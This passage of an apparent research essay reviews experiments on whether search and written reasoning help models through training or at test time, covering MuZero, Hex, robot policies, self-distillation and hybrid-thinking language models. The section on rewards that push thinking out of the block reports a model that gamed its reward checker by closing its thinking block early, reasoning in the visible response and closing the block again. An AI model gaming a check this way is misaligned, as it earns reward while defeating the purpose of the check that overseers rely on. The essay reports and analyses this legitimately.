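AlphaGo Zero's search uses the rules of Go to predict what follows each move. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learns its own model of what follows, so it can also plan in video games. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) found that longer searches helped a trained MuZero much less in Atari games than in Go. In Atari, MuZero played well even when it followed its network without searching, and the paper suggested that the network had learned to "internalise the benefits of search".

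*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested this on eight tasks. Three were the video games Hero, Ms. Pacman and Minipacman, a simplified Pacman with a new maze each time. Another two were Go on a small 9×9 board and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In the other three, the program controlled a simulated body and had to make a cheetah run, a humanoid stand, or a double pendulum called Acrobot swing up and balance.

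MuZero uses search to produce the targets that its network learns to imitate, to choose the moves that generate training data, and to choose moves at test time. Hamrick and colleagues trained versions that lacked some of these uses. They scored each version on a scale from 0 for an untrained network to 100 for the full program, and took the median over the tasks.

| Version | Learning targets | Moves during training | Moves at test time | Median score |
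|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step of lookahead | Network only | Network only | 46.7 |
| Learn | Full search | Network only | Network only | 68.5 |
| Data | One step of lookahead | Full search | Network only | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | Full search | Full search | Network only | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | Full search | Full search | Full search | 100 |

This comparison tests whether thinking can help more through training than at deployment. One-Step corresponds to the model trained and tested with thinking off. Full search during training raised the median by 43.6 points even when the agent acted without search, and adding search at test time raised it by only another 9.7. By this measure, search helped more through training, even though One-Step's training targets already included a little planning.

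The two uses of search in training helped in different ways. The network learns from better targets which move to prefer in a position, and better moves lead it to positions it would otherwise rarely reach. In Sokoban, the Learn version scored 69.4 and the Data version scored 0. In Minipacman, the Data version scored 104.9, slightly more than the full program, and the Learn version scored 67.6. Looking just two steps ahead in training was enough for reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, although Go still improved with deeper search.

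On six of the eight tasks, the Learn+Data version kept at least 87% of the full program's score. The exceptions were Go, at 55.5%, and Acrobot, at 32.6%. Without search at test time, MuZero's win rate in Go against Pachi, a program that plays like a strong amateur, fell from 72% to 40%. The thesis fails in Acrobot, where search at test time added 67 points and everything in training together added only about 33. Whether a task will need search at test time is hard to predict from its description. The network alone solved 85% of Sokoban puzzles, against 97% with search, even though Sokoban looks like a planning problem.

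A small gain from search at test time doesn't prove that the network has absorbed the search, because the search itself may be poor. The 2023 study *What model does MuZero learn?* provides some evidence for this. In its experiments, planning with MuZero's learned model failed completely in the game Breakout and in a simulated moon landing unless the network's own move preferences guided it. Even with that guidance, planning in Breakout couldn't beat the network alone.

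Hamrick and colleagues checked for this by giving trained agents a perfect simulator in place of the learned model, on every task except Go. With the simulator, searches of 25 to 625 simulations improved on the normal program by a median of only about 2 percentage points across tasks. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled, but the simulator also revealed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. With the learned model, increasing the search to 625 simulations lowered the median by 4.7 points, possibly because model errors built up over longer plans.

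Another experiment replaced the tree search with a search that tries every move in turn and ignores the network's preferences. Performance collapsed, even with the perfect simulator. The network's value estimates were probably unreliable for moves it would seldom make, and the new search kept trying those moves.

Hamrick and colleagues tested whether search helps most on unfamiliar problems, where a network can't rely on what it has learned. They trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then gave them new ones. Planning with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores dropped sharply. Planning with the perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of agents trained on the new kind of maze. Search could not make up for a network whose policy and value estimates didn't carry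 over to the new mazes.

### The exchange rate in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search extra training can replace in Hex. He trained about 200 AlphaZero agents of different sizes for different lengths of time, then varied their search on a 9×9 board from 1 to 512 positions. For the same playing strength, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the test-time compute needed by a factor of about 15. This trade ends when the search is down to a single position, because the agent is then using only its network.

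Jones had expected search at test time to take much less computation than training. He attributes the result to search having to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves across all positions.

Trading more training for less search is worthwhile only if the program will play enough moves. Suppose the original training takes as much compute as searching for a million moves. Training ten times as much adds the compute of searching for nine million more, but reduces the compute for each move to a fifteenth. The extra training then saves compute overall after about 9.6 million moves. Ord describes this difference in compute use.

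The exchange rate covers all uses of extra training compute, including larger networks and longer runs. All of Jones's agents searched 64 positions per move in training, so he did not measure the effect of training without search. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros found that strength grew similarly with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but the fifteen-for-ten rate comes from Hex.

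### How far a chain of thought resembles a search

A search in Go compares moves using the exact position that follows each one and a numerical estimate of how good that position is. A chain of thought usually has neither. A reasoning model samples each step from the same probabilities that training is meant to improve. It can abandon an approach and go back, but the judgment that the approach failed also comes from the model, and may be wrong for the same reason the approach was.

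A language model can learn to search properly if it is also taught the skills that search requires. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to track the board, list the legal moves and estimate each move's chance of winning. Existing game engines provided those estimates for the training data. The model reached grandmaster level in chess when a separate program used it to run a tree search. Schultz and colleagues also trained the model to write out the search as text, up to three moves deep, and it played better when allowed a larger search. Competition mathematics has no comparable engine to score every unfinished solution.

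Ordinary RLVR has more in common with REINFORCE than with expert iteration. REINFORCE is an older algorithm that makes a network's own successful moves more likely, so the network has to discover good plans by itself. Anthony and colleagues compared the two methods in Hex from the same starting network, and expert iteration produced stronger networks faster. Some language-model training is also called expert iteration. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a form that samples several reasoning texts per question, scores each against their average and trains the model on the selected ones. Here the expert is the same model with its worse attempts removed, and the model learns to write better reasoning rather than to answer without it.

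Expert iteration in games trains the network to do exactly what it must do without search, which is to look at a board and choose a move. RLVR doesn't train no-thinking mode directly. This is the most important difference when applying the MuZero results to reasoning models, and it makes the game results better evidence for adding a distillation step than for expecting RLVR alone to make thinking unnecessary.

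Results from these agents are also better evidence about no-thinking mode than about direct answers. A Sokoban agent without search sees the new board after every move, so it can build on its earlier moves, much as a model can build on the steps in its visible response. Solving the puzzle this way can take many runs of the network.

Zhang and Parkes (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, applied the full cycle to a language model, with a chain of thought in place of the search. They first taught a small model to add numbers of up to six digits, both directly and with written steps. For longer numbers, the model used written steps to reduce the problem one digit at a time, guessed the whole answer at each stage and took a majority vote. It then trained to give those answers without the steps, and moved on to numbers one digit longer. It learned to add 29-digit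 numbers with over 98% accuracy, although no one gave it a correct answer for numbers longer than six digits.

The cycle eventually broke down because errors in one round became training data for the next. Checking answers for consistency delayed this, but the model had nothing like the rules of Go or a game's final result to correct its errors. Addition is also a favourable case because a fixed-depth circuit can add two numbers of any length by working out all the carries in parallel. The experiment therefore shows that a model can absorb written steps when a shortcut exists, but not what would happen on a task without one.

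## Experiments that train with reasoning and test without it

With MuZero, researchers could switch search off in training, in play or in both. The closest experiment with written reasoning comes from robotics. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) studied vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and an instruction such as "put the mushroom in the pot" and output tokens that encode a robot arm's next movement. Developers make these models by taking a model that already handles images and text and training it to imitate recorded demonstrations.

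Before each action, some of these models also write a plan, the current subtask, a description of the movement, and the positions of the gripper and the relevant objects. This reasoning helps robots cope with new objects and scenes, but it is slow. On one graphics card, a model without reasoning chose three or four actions per second, while a model of the same design with reasoning took two or three seconds per action.

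### What reasoning does for a robot

Chen and colleagues considered three explanations for the benefit. Predicting object positions and subtasks could give the model better internal representations of the scene. The reasoning could also make learning easier, because the model can first learn to turn "move left" into an action and only later learn to get from an image to an action. Or the reasoning could help only because its extra tokens give the model more computation.

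They built training variants to separate these explanations, all using the same demonstrations. Three of them test the first explanation:

- In pre-training, the model learns to write the reasoning and afterwards learns to act without it.
- In co-training, it learns both at once, with half of each batch containing only reasoning and half only actions.
- In dropout, it learns to write the reasoning and then the action in one sequence, but some examples leave the reasoning out, so it also learns to act directly.

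A variant called scaffolding tests whether reasoning makes learning easier. It resembles dropout, except that the model reads the reasoning without learning to produce it. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of extra computation by putting up to 300 empty tokens before each action, both in training and at test time.

The simulated tests used LIBERO-90, a set of 90 household tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. Each of nine policies made 50 attempts at every task under three conditions, for a total of 121,500 trials. In the two harder conditions, objects started in unfamiliar positions, and one of these conditions also had distracting objects nearby.

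| Training | Before each action at test time | Success on standard tasks | Average over three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | Nothing | 82.0% | 67.4% |
| Full reasoning | Written reasoning | 90.8% | 76.6% |
| Dropout | Nothing | 89.4% | 76.4% |
| Pre-training | Nothing | 87.1% | 72.8% |
| Scaffolding | Nothing | 84.1% | 70.3% |
| Co-training | Nothing | 84.2% | 69.3% |
| Empty tokens | 100 empty tokens | 79.5% | 63.9% |

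These figures include a model trained and tested without reasoning on the same tasks, a comparison that most studies of language models lack. Training with dropout raised success by 9.0 points even when the robot acted without reasoning. Writing the reasoning at test time added another 0.2 points, less than the standard error. In this simulation, reasoning therefore helped almost entirely through training. Under the in-context account, success without reasoning should have fallen back to about 67%, but it did not.

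The variants also show that the model had to learn both to produce the reasoning and to act on it. Scaffolding, which gives the model the same reasoning texts as dropout but doesn't teach it to write them, gained only 2.9 points, so the extra information in the texts can't explain the whole benefit of dropout. Co-training, which teaches the model to write the texts but never lets it use them when choosing an action, gained 1.9 points. Chen and colleagues suspect that in co-training the model learns to act before its representations have improved, and then has little reason to change how it acts, but they did not examine the models' internals to check.

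Empty tokens lowered success by about four points. Chen and colleagues conclude that a lack of computation was not holding the model back, but empty tokens add only parallel computation. They don't lengthen the chain of dependent calculations, as written steps do. The dropout policy did just as well without its reasoning, which is stronger evidence against the in-context account.

### The same policies on a real arm

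Chen and colleagues then ran 444 trials on a real robot, using the actions-only policy, the full-reasoning policy and the two variants that did best in simulation, pre-training and dropout. Full reasoning succeeded in 77.5% of trials, pre-training in 69.4%, dropout in 60.4% and actions only in 50.5%. The standard errors are between four and five percentage points.

The answer depends on which variant represents the benefit of training. With no reasoning at test time, pre-training on reasoning added 18.9 points and dropout added 9.9. Full reasoning scored only 8.1 points higher than pre-training, but 17.1 points higher than dropout. Dropout better reflects what happens when someone switches off a given robot's reasoning, because Chen and colleagues trained it in nearly the same way as the full-reasoning policy. The pre-training result is more useful for estimating how much of the benefit a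 developer could keep by planning for a robot that never reasons in use, although pre-training takes more training steps. The 8.1-point gap and the 9.9-point gain are small enough to be partly chance.

Without reasoning, performance fell most on tasks with unfamiliar objects or movements. When told to reach for a ketchup bottle, a wrench or a mallet, the full-reasoning policy succeeded in 66.7% of attempts, the dropout policy in 22.2% and the pre-training policy in none. Without reasoning, the dropout policy tended to pick up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. When it wrote its reasoning, it first marked where the object was or noted that the arm had to move higher. But when the task was to move a mushroom or carrot to the left or right of the other, the dropout and pre-training policies succeeded every time, compared with 75% for full reasoning. Each policy made only about nine attempts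 per task, so the per-task figures are rough.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between the two settings to how varied the reasoning is. In LIBERO-90, the plans and object labels for a given task hardly change, so the model can memorise them. The real robot's training data covers thousands of tasks. If they are right, the simulated result may reflect the narrow set of tasks more than reasoning in general.

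The study provides little evidence about the elicitation account, because prompting usually can't get these models to reason about robot movements. Developers have to teach them to do so using annotations that other models write. The study also differs from RLVR in ways that favour the learned behaviour account. Training on examples without reasoning directly improves the robot's ability to act without reasoning, which is how it later acts. The tasks depend mostly on perception, and like the Sokoban agent, the robot sees the result of each movement before it chooses the next.

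### Distilling a model's own corrections

The robots learned from reasoning that other models had written, but a language model can also write its own reasoning and then learn to manage with less of it, as Zhang and Parkes's model did with addition. *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to self-correction in competition mathematics and programming. It used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which write fairly short solutions without long thinking.

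In the first stage, the model attempts each problem and a program checks the answer. If the answer is wrong, the software adds an instruction to start over. If it is right, the software adds an instruction to rephrase the solution. He et al. kept 6,000 cases in which the second version was correct. They trained the model to write the second version when given the first, and also to write the entire sequence from the question alone. The Qwen model's average over eight tests rose from 49.8% to 57.6%. Its responses also became very long, because it now often rejected an attempt and began again.

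The second stage trains the model to do without these detours. A student copy sees only the question $x$ and writes a response $y$. A frozen teacher copy sees the question, the complete response and a phrase $c$ that indicates whether it was right. At every token, the student adjusts its probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\|\;\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y,c,y_{<t})\big)$$

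where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $y_{<t}$ is the response up to token $t$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The teacher can use a finished attempt and its result, and the student has to reach the same probabilities without them.

After this stage, the Qwen model averaged 60.3% with about half as many tokens as before. Phrases such as "wait" became rarer while accuracy rose. In one example, the original model made a false claim. After the first stage, the model made a mistake and then started over. After the second, it identified the difficulty in advance and avoided it. The Olmo model improved from 41.1% to 50.3% after the first stage and to 51.5% after the second. Part of the second gain may come from practice on new problems, since the two stages used different questions.

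The result is hard to reconcile with a version of the in-context account in which a model must write out a correction each time it benefits from one. It doesn't show whether the model could answer directly, because even the final model writes a full solution. The model also had to have the skill before distillation could compress it. When He and colleagues skipped the first stage, the second barely improved the model.

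Self-distillation fine-tuning, a related method, had the opposite effect on a model that thinks. The teacher copy sees a high-quality worked solution, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities without seeing the solution. This raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average slightly, to 51.2%. When He and colleagues used it on Qwen3-4B with thinking on during training, the model got worse at competition mathematics. They describe this as preliminary evidence and point out that long thinking contains false starts and partial corrections that aren't mistakes. A teacher that has the solution doesn't need to explore, so matching its probabilities may train useful exploration out of the student.

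This result counts against any general claim that thinking improves training. Thinking can help only if the training method credits it. RLVR can credit a false start that eventually led to the right answer, whereas token-by-token imitation may penalise it. The experiment does not test whether a gain made with thinking persists when the model is tested without thinking, so it can't distinguish between the in-context and learned behaviour accounts.

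### Agents that look things up

A search agent answers a question by querying a collection of documents, reading the results and deciding whether to search again. In *Learning to Program Retrievals*, Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights to search Wikipedia this way. Their agents write short programs that can combine several searches, rank the results and pass on only the best documents.

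Reinforcement learning can only reward programs the model happens to write. In one comparison, the smaller model stopped using the ranking tool almost immediately, before it could learn that the tool was useful. Kim and colleagues therefore added a search over programs that runs only in training. After 200 training steps, software took programs from the model's weaker attempts and changed them slightly, for example by fetching more documents or using another search method. It ran each variant and checked whether the results contained enough evidence to answer the question. The model trained briefly on the variants that passed, and then reinforcement learning continued.

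The smaller model's average over seven sets of questions rose from 48.7% to 51.5%, and the larger model's from 52.2% to 53.1%. On two question sets used in training, the smaller model improved by 1.6 and 2.1 points before any further reinforcement learning. These gains come from training, because at test time the agent writes its programs without trying out variants. Training benefited from a search that could not be run at deployment, because it checks the retrieved text against known supporting passages or the known answer, and a user's question comes with neither. Ordinary software does this search, and the model's thinking plays no part in it.

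Kim and colleagues also compared the agents with thinking on and off. Thinking usually helped when they only prompted a model to search. With a method that alternates written reasoning and retrieval, the smaller model scored 28.9% with thinking off and 33.9% with it on. After reinforcement learning with Search-R1, an earlier method for training search agents, both models scored slightly lower with thinking on. The smaller model scored 46.9% with it off and 46.0% with it on, and the larger scored 49.4% with it off and 47.8% with it on.

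Kim and colleagues seem to have changed the training mode along with the test mode, since they explain the lower scores by saying that agents trained with thinking made fewer searches and spent many more tokens on reasoning. Allowing twice as much reasoning didn't help, because the agents used up the additional tokens too. If the training mode did change, the comparison is between two differently trained agents. It doesn't show what happens when thinking is switched off in an agent trained with it, so the scores don't establish that training made thinking unnecessary, even though they appear to at first.

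Turning off Qwen3's thinking mode may not have removed the reasoning either. Kim and colleagues ran their own agent in no-thinking mode, but they prompted it to reason in writing each time it got new information. The result therefore fits both the in-context account and the learned behaviour account. It does show that long thinking can compete with something more useful, in this case another search.

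### Visual puzzles with and without thinking

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Jigsaw-R1*, removed written reasoning more thoroughly. They cut photographs into pieces, shuffled them, and asked small vision-language models where two of the pieces belonged relative to each other. Some models had to write their thinking first, while others had to answer immediately with a single letter. Both groups trained with GRPO on two-piece puzzles, where guessing is right half the time.

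| Model | Two pieces, trained with thinking | Two pieces, trained on direct answers | Other visual tests, trained with thinking | Other visual tests, trained on direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.8% | 98.9% | 72.0% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 96.8% | 98.8% | 60.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 70.3% | 98.6% | 60.0% | 67.7% |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 99.3% | 99.3% | 56.7% | 71.0% |

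Before training, all of these models scored below chance or within a few points of it when they answered the puzzles directly. Afterwards, their direct answers were almost always right. The in-context account can't explain that gain, because the models wrote no reasoning steps before answering. The training also carried over to other tests, such as counting objects and judging distances. On those tests, the models trained with thinking still did worse than the direct-answer models had done before any training on puzzles.

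The models did not need thinking as a training signal here, and it may have hindered their learning. Wang and colleagues gave the direct-answer models 2,000 training steps and the thinking models only 1,000, so the comparison somewhat favours direct answers. But they also cite three other 2025 studies of visual tasks in which training for direct answers often worked better.

Even the models that wrote out their thinking may not have relied on it. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge whether the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's reasoning was consistent with its final answer. As training went on, the answers became more accurate but the reasoning became less consistent with them. InternVL2.5-2B learned a shortcut and often wrote only the final answer in its thinking block. If the thinking has little bearing on the answer, rewarding the answer is close to training the model to answer directly,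 and the gain might well remain when the thinking block is empty. Wang and colleagues apparently tested each model only in the mode it had trained in, so they did not measure this.

The study offers some support for the elicitation account of how models reason, though not of how well they reason. The models already checked their work and revisited earlier steps before training, and training made them do so more often. It is harder to tell whether they could already solve the puzzles. Each puzzle has only two possible answers, so a model that guesses will soon get it right, and pass@k can't distinguish guessing from an existing ability.

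Thinking may still be useful for images. Both groups stayed close to chance on puzzles with four pieces in a square, though neither had trained on them. In a small informal trial, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model with access to tools, could solve such puzzles. The two-piece puzzle may be a task a network can do in one pass.

### Crossing the training mode with the test mode

In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train three copies of the hybrid model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with thinking on, one with an empty thinking block, and one with a prompt they designed to produce a moderate amount of reasoning. That prompt follows the empty block with a new reasoning section that begins with "Okay". They then tested each copy with thinking on and off on the AIME competition problems of 2022 to 2024.

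| Additional training | Score, thinking off | Tokens, thinking off | Score, thinking on | Tokens, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 4,520 | 71.6% | 16,847 |
| Thinking on | 19.3% | 7,624 | 69.8% | 13,330 |
| Thinking off | 62.9% | 13,591 | 72.0% | 18,980 |
| Moderate reasoning | 27.6% | 7,114 | 72.4% | 15,318 |

With thinking turned off at test time, the model trained with thinking scored 19.3%, while the model trained without it scored 62.9%. By this measure, training with thinking lowered the no-thinking score by 43.6 points. Turning thinking on at test time raised the score of the model trained with thinking by 50.5 points. These results contradict the thesis that thinking helps mainly through training.

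The comparison is less damaging than it looks, though, because training with thinking did not improve the model even when it was allowed to think, so there was no gain to carry over to no-thinking mode. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model having already learned to think in a uniform way. Its attempts at a problem therefore varied little, and GRPO learns from differences between attempts. The starting model had also been through extensive reasoning training at Alibaba. Any effect of that training is already included in the 21.3% in the first row, and the table doesn't show how large it is.

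Training with thinking off probably succeeded because much of the thinking moved into the visible response, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The model's no-thinking responses tripled in length, to slightly more than the model trained with thinking wrote with its thinking on. The word "wait" appeared in them 11,936 times, up from 447 before training. This result favours the in-context account, because it is what one would expect if the model needs written steps to solve these problems.

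Length is only part of the explanation. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B. After training with thinking off, the model wrote 17,421 tokens per problem in no-thinking mode and scored 36.7%. A copy trained and tested with thinking on scored 61.1% with 13,347 tokens per problem. After training with thinking on, the 8-billion-weight model also wrote more in no-thinking mode than it had before, but scored slightly lower. Writing more tokens doesn't help much unless the model has learned to use them well, and what it has learned seems to depend on the mode it is in.

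Yang and colleagues also trained separate copies of the models on science problems and found a similar but weaker pattern on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Training with thinking off raised the larger model's no-thinking score from 37.5% to 47.8%, while its responses grew from 1,335 tokens to 4,435. Training with thinking on lowered the no-thinking score from 37.5% to 34.7%.

This design could rule out the learned behaviour account for RLVR if training with thinking produced a large gain in thinking mode and none of that gain appeared in no-thinking mode. The experiment would have to start from a base model, where such training still produces large gains, and limit the length of the visible response so that the model can't reason there instead.

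## Turning thinking off in finished models

Anyone with access to a finished reasoning model can turn its thinking off and compare the scores. This takes far less compute than training several copies of a model, and outsiders can do it with some commercial models. The drop in score is the deployment benefit of thinking. The remaining score is harder to interpret because it may come from reasoning training, from other training, or from steps the model still writes in its visible response.

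### A dummy thinking block

Ma and colleagues ran most of their tests of the dummy thinking block on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In the published examples, the two modes differed in their prompts as well as in the block. One prompt asked the model to think carefully and reason step by step, and the other asked it to answer "directly without any thinking process".

One of their examples asks for the product xy, where x and y are greater than 1 and

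$$\log_x(y^x)=\log_y(x^{4y})=10$$

In the short solution, moving the exponents in front of the logarithms gives x·log_x(y) = 10 and 4y·log_y(x) = 10. The two logarithms are reciprocals, so multiplying the equations gives 4xy = 100, and xy is 25. With thinking on, the model used 6,099 tokens. It reached 25 fairly early, expressed doubt about it, tried x = 5, estimated an intermediate quantity to three decimal places by trial and error, and then returned to 25. With the dummy block turning thinking off, it used 373 tokens, but it still wrote out its working, starting by applying the exponent rule to the first equation, instead of answering directly.

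Ma and colleagues used seven problem sets. Three came from the American competitions AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, and a fourth was the mathematics part of OlympiadBench. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and MiniF2F and ProofNet require formal proofs that the program Lean can check. On the two proof sets, the model did as well without thinking as with it, and used less than a third of the tokens. On the other five, it did worse without thinking when it had one attempt per problem. That gap narrowed with more attempts and had closed by the largest number tried, 16 or 64 depending on the set.

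On these problems, thinking mostly made a correct answer more likely on any one try, and did little to expand the set of problems the model could solve at least once. The elicitation account therefore seems to apply to thinking too, though a model making 64 attempts may sometimes guess the right number. Guessing can't explain the results on the proof sets, because Lean rejects invalid proofs.

Ma and colleagues also found some evidence for the learned behaviour account. They tested Qwen-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model with the same architecture as the reasoning model. Given enough attempts, it caught up with the reasoning model on AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench, but it stayed well behind on AIME and LiveCodeBench, even when the reasoning model had its thinking off. Some benefit of the reasoning model's training therefore survived without the thinking block. But the reasoning model was trained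 by distillation on finished solutions from R1, a model about twenty times its size, and in no-thinking mode it has to write the same kind of solution. A model trained with RLVR learns only from its own attempts, and might keep less of the benefit with thinking off.

### Equal budgets and parallel attempts

A second comparison gave both modes about the same number of tokens. When a response reached the token limit, the software cut it off and made the model state a final answer. With 700 tokens on AMC 2023, the model scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it. No-thinking mode generally stayed ahead up to about 3,000 tokens, but at around 3,500, thinking was better on a single attempt. On LiveCodeBench, however, thinking led on single attempts even with small budgets, probably because emptying the thinking block hardly shortened the responses there.

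These results are useful to someone who is limited to short responses, but they don't show that thinking is useless. A 700-token limit stops the model in the middle of a search that normally takes thousands of tokens, so it has to guess. A model trained to think briefly might have used the same 700 tokens much better.

Ma and colleagues also ran many short attempts in parallel and picked one answer. On MiniF2F, they used Lean to pick it. Short attempts without thinking then solved 36.4% of the problems, against 34.8% for one full-length attempt with thinking, and used about a quarter of the tokens in total. For mathematics without a checker, they took a vote among the attempts, weighted by the model's confidence in each. On OlympiadBench this scored 55.8%, against 54.1% for a single attempt with full thinking, and the user would have waited about a ninth as long. On AIME 2024, with 3,500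 tokens per attempt, voting scored 50.0% without thinking and 46.7% with it, a difference of only one problem out of 30.

Parallel attempts can't pass results to one another. If several short ones can replace a long one, the model probably spent much of the long one trying different approaches, rather than following a single chain of thousands of dependent steps. That fits the earlier suggestion that the search for an approach is the part of competition mathematics that training could most easily absorb. But parallel attempts also use computation at deployment, so their success doesn't show that training has absorbed that search yet.

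### Reasoning that moves into the response

Models built to run with or without thinking can do a lot of reasoning in the visible response. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the hybrid model Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model of similar size that has no thinking mode. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, mostly easier than those on AIME.

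| Test | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.8% (4,384 tokens) | 82.9% (958 tokens) | 59.9% (703 tokens) |
| GPQA | 59.1% (7,451 tokens) | 47.9% (1,365 tokens) | 30.2% (775 tokens) |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% (11,395 tokens) | 24.0% (4,062 tokens) | 6.7% (1,729 tokens) |

With thinking off, Qwen3-8B keeps 70% of its lead over the older model on MATH-500, 61% on GPQA and 31% on AIME 2024. These figures overstate how much of the benefit of reasoning training remains, because Qwen3's pre-training also differed from the older model's. The more informative result is that the model loses more of its lead on harder mathematics, even though its visible responses are longer with thinking off.

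Some of that writing reads like thinking. Words such as "wait" and "hmm" appeared 184 times in Qwen3-8B's no-thinking responses on AIME 2024 and never in the older model's. Wang and colleagues also had another language model judge the no-thinking responses of three Qwen3 models, and it found reasoning in 92% to 100% of them. The judge counted any chain of thought in the visible response, including an ordinary worked solution, which makes the high percentages less surprising. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the no-thinking mode of such models as a softened form of thinking.

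Wang and colleagues then trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 80,000 examples each. They trained one copy only on thinking examples, one only on no-thinking examples, and the hybrid copy on a mixture of the two.

| Copy and test mode | MATH-500 | Tokens | AIME 2024 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-thinking copy, thinking off | 53.1% | 430 | 2.3% | 583 |
| Hybrid copy, thinking off | 77.4% | 2,971 | 5.0% | 854 |
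| Hybrid copy, thinking on | 86.1% | 4,539 | 29.3% | 12,615 |

The first row approximates the fifth number that the two-by-two table lacked, the score of a model trained and tested with thinking off. On MATH-500, adding thinking to the training raised the no-thinking score by 24 points, while turning thinking on at test time added only 9 more. These scores fit the thesis but don't establish it, because the hybrid copy largely carried on thinking outside the block when thinking was off. Its responses in that mode were seven times as long as the other copy's and contained 64,622 reflective words like "wait", while the other copy's contained none.

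On AIME 2024, the hybrid copy's reasoning did not carry over to its no-thinking responses, which averaged under 900 tokens and contained one reflective word in total. Training with thinking added less than 3 points to the no-thinking score, while turning thinking on added 24, as the in-context account predicts. The experiment is weakened by its use of different sources for the two kinds of example. R1 wrote the thinking examples, and the no-thinking ones came from an existing collection of worked solutions, so the copies also differed in the quality of the solutions they learned from.

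When thinking is turned off, some of the reasoning that moves into the answer is unnecessary. Wang and colleagues changed the mix and order of a hybrid model's training examples, which cut its no-thinking responses on MATH-500 from 1,085 tokens to 585 and the number of reflective words from 5,917 to 522, without reducing accuracy. Length alone is therefore a poor measure of how much a model depends on written steps.

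### Rewards that push thinking out of the block

Reinforcement learning can move a model's reasoning out of the thinking block and into the response, even when developers don't intend it. Some developers train a model to decide whether to think, and give a higher reward for a correct answer without thinking. In *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined a small model trained this way with a method called AutoThink. After the first stage of training, its responses to AIME 2024 problems averaged 11,976 tokens with thinking and 10,845 without. In one example, the model closed its thinking block immediately, reasoned at length in the response, and then closed the block a second time. It received the higher reward because the software checked only whether the block closed at the start.

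Gan and colleagues closed this loophole by setting a length limit on no-thinking responses for each problem. The limit was twice the average length of the visible solutions that the model wrote after thinking about that problem. No-thinking responses on AIME 2024 then averaged 995 tokens, but the model chose that mode for only 1.7% of its AIME responses, compared with 22.8% for the AutoThink model.

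It is tempting to conclude that the model needed to think on the other 98%. The rewards suggest more caution. A response with thinking earned 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. A short response without thinking earned 2 if correct and −1 if wrong. If the model would succeed with probability q by thinking and p without it, skipping the thinking pays only when

$$2p-(1-p)>q,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{1+q}{3}$$

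The trained model solved about 38% of AIME 2024 problems. On a problem it solves 38% of the time with thinking, it would gain by skipping thinking only if it could succeed more than 46% of the time without it. The rule thus favours thinking on hard problems even where thinking adds nothing. On easier problems, it favours skipping. If the model always solves a problem with thinking, it would still gain by skipping whenever its success rate without thinking is above two-thirds.

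In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) estimated how much of a gain in no-thinking mode depends on displaced thinking. They further trained two Qwen3 models and MiniCPM4.1-8B in no-thinking mode only, using GRPO and two other methods, and tested them on 120 competition problems. For each original model, they calculated the average difference in activations (the numbers one layer passes to the next) between thinking and no-thinking responses. In most of the models that improved, training had shifted activations along this difference, towards the thinking state.

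Liu and Honavar then reversed the shift by subtracting as much of the difference as training had added while a trained model was writing its response. Across nine versions that had improved and moved towards the thinking state, they attribute between 42% and 79% of the gain to the shift. Subtracting a random pattern had almost no effect. Two other versions had become worse in training and had moved away from the thinking state. Reversing that movement raised the models' accuracy, so the intervention is unlikely to lower scores merely by damaging the model.

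In the opposite test, Liu and Honavar added the difference to the original models without any training, and accuracy rose by 92% to 110% of the gain from the best training run. The models also wrote far more reflective words. So when training appears to improve a model in no-thinking mode, most of the gain can be something the model could already do with thinking on. Zhu and colleagues draw the same distinction between adding a capability and changing how a model reaches one it already has.

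The remaining 21% to 58% might be real learning, or it might be displaced thinking that this measure doesn't detect. All of this training took place with thinking off, so the result provides little evidence about what models retain from training with thinking on. It does show that a high no-thinking score needs to be reported with response length before it can count as evidence for the learned behaviour account.

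### The dispute over Claude 3.7 Sonnet

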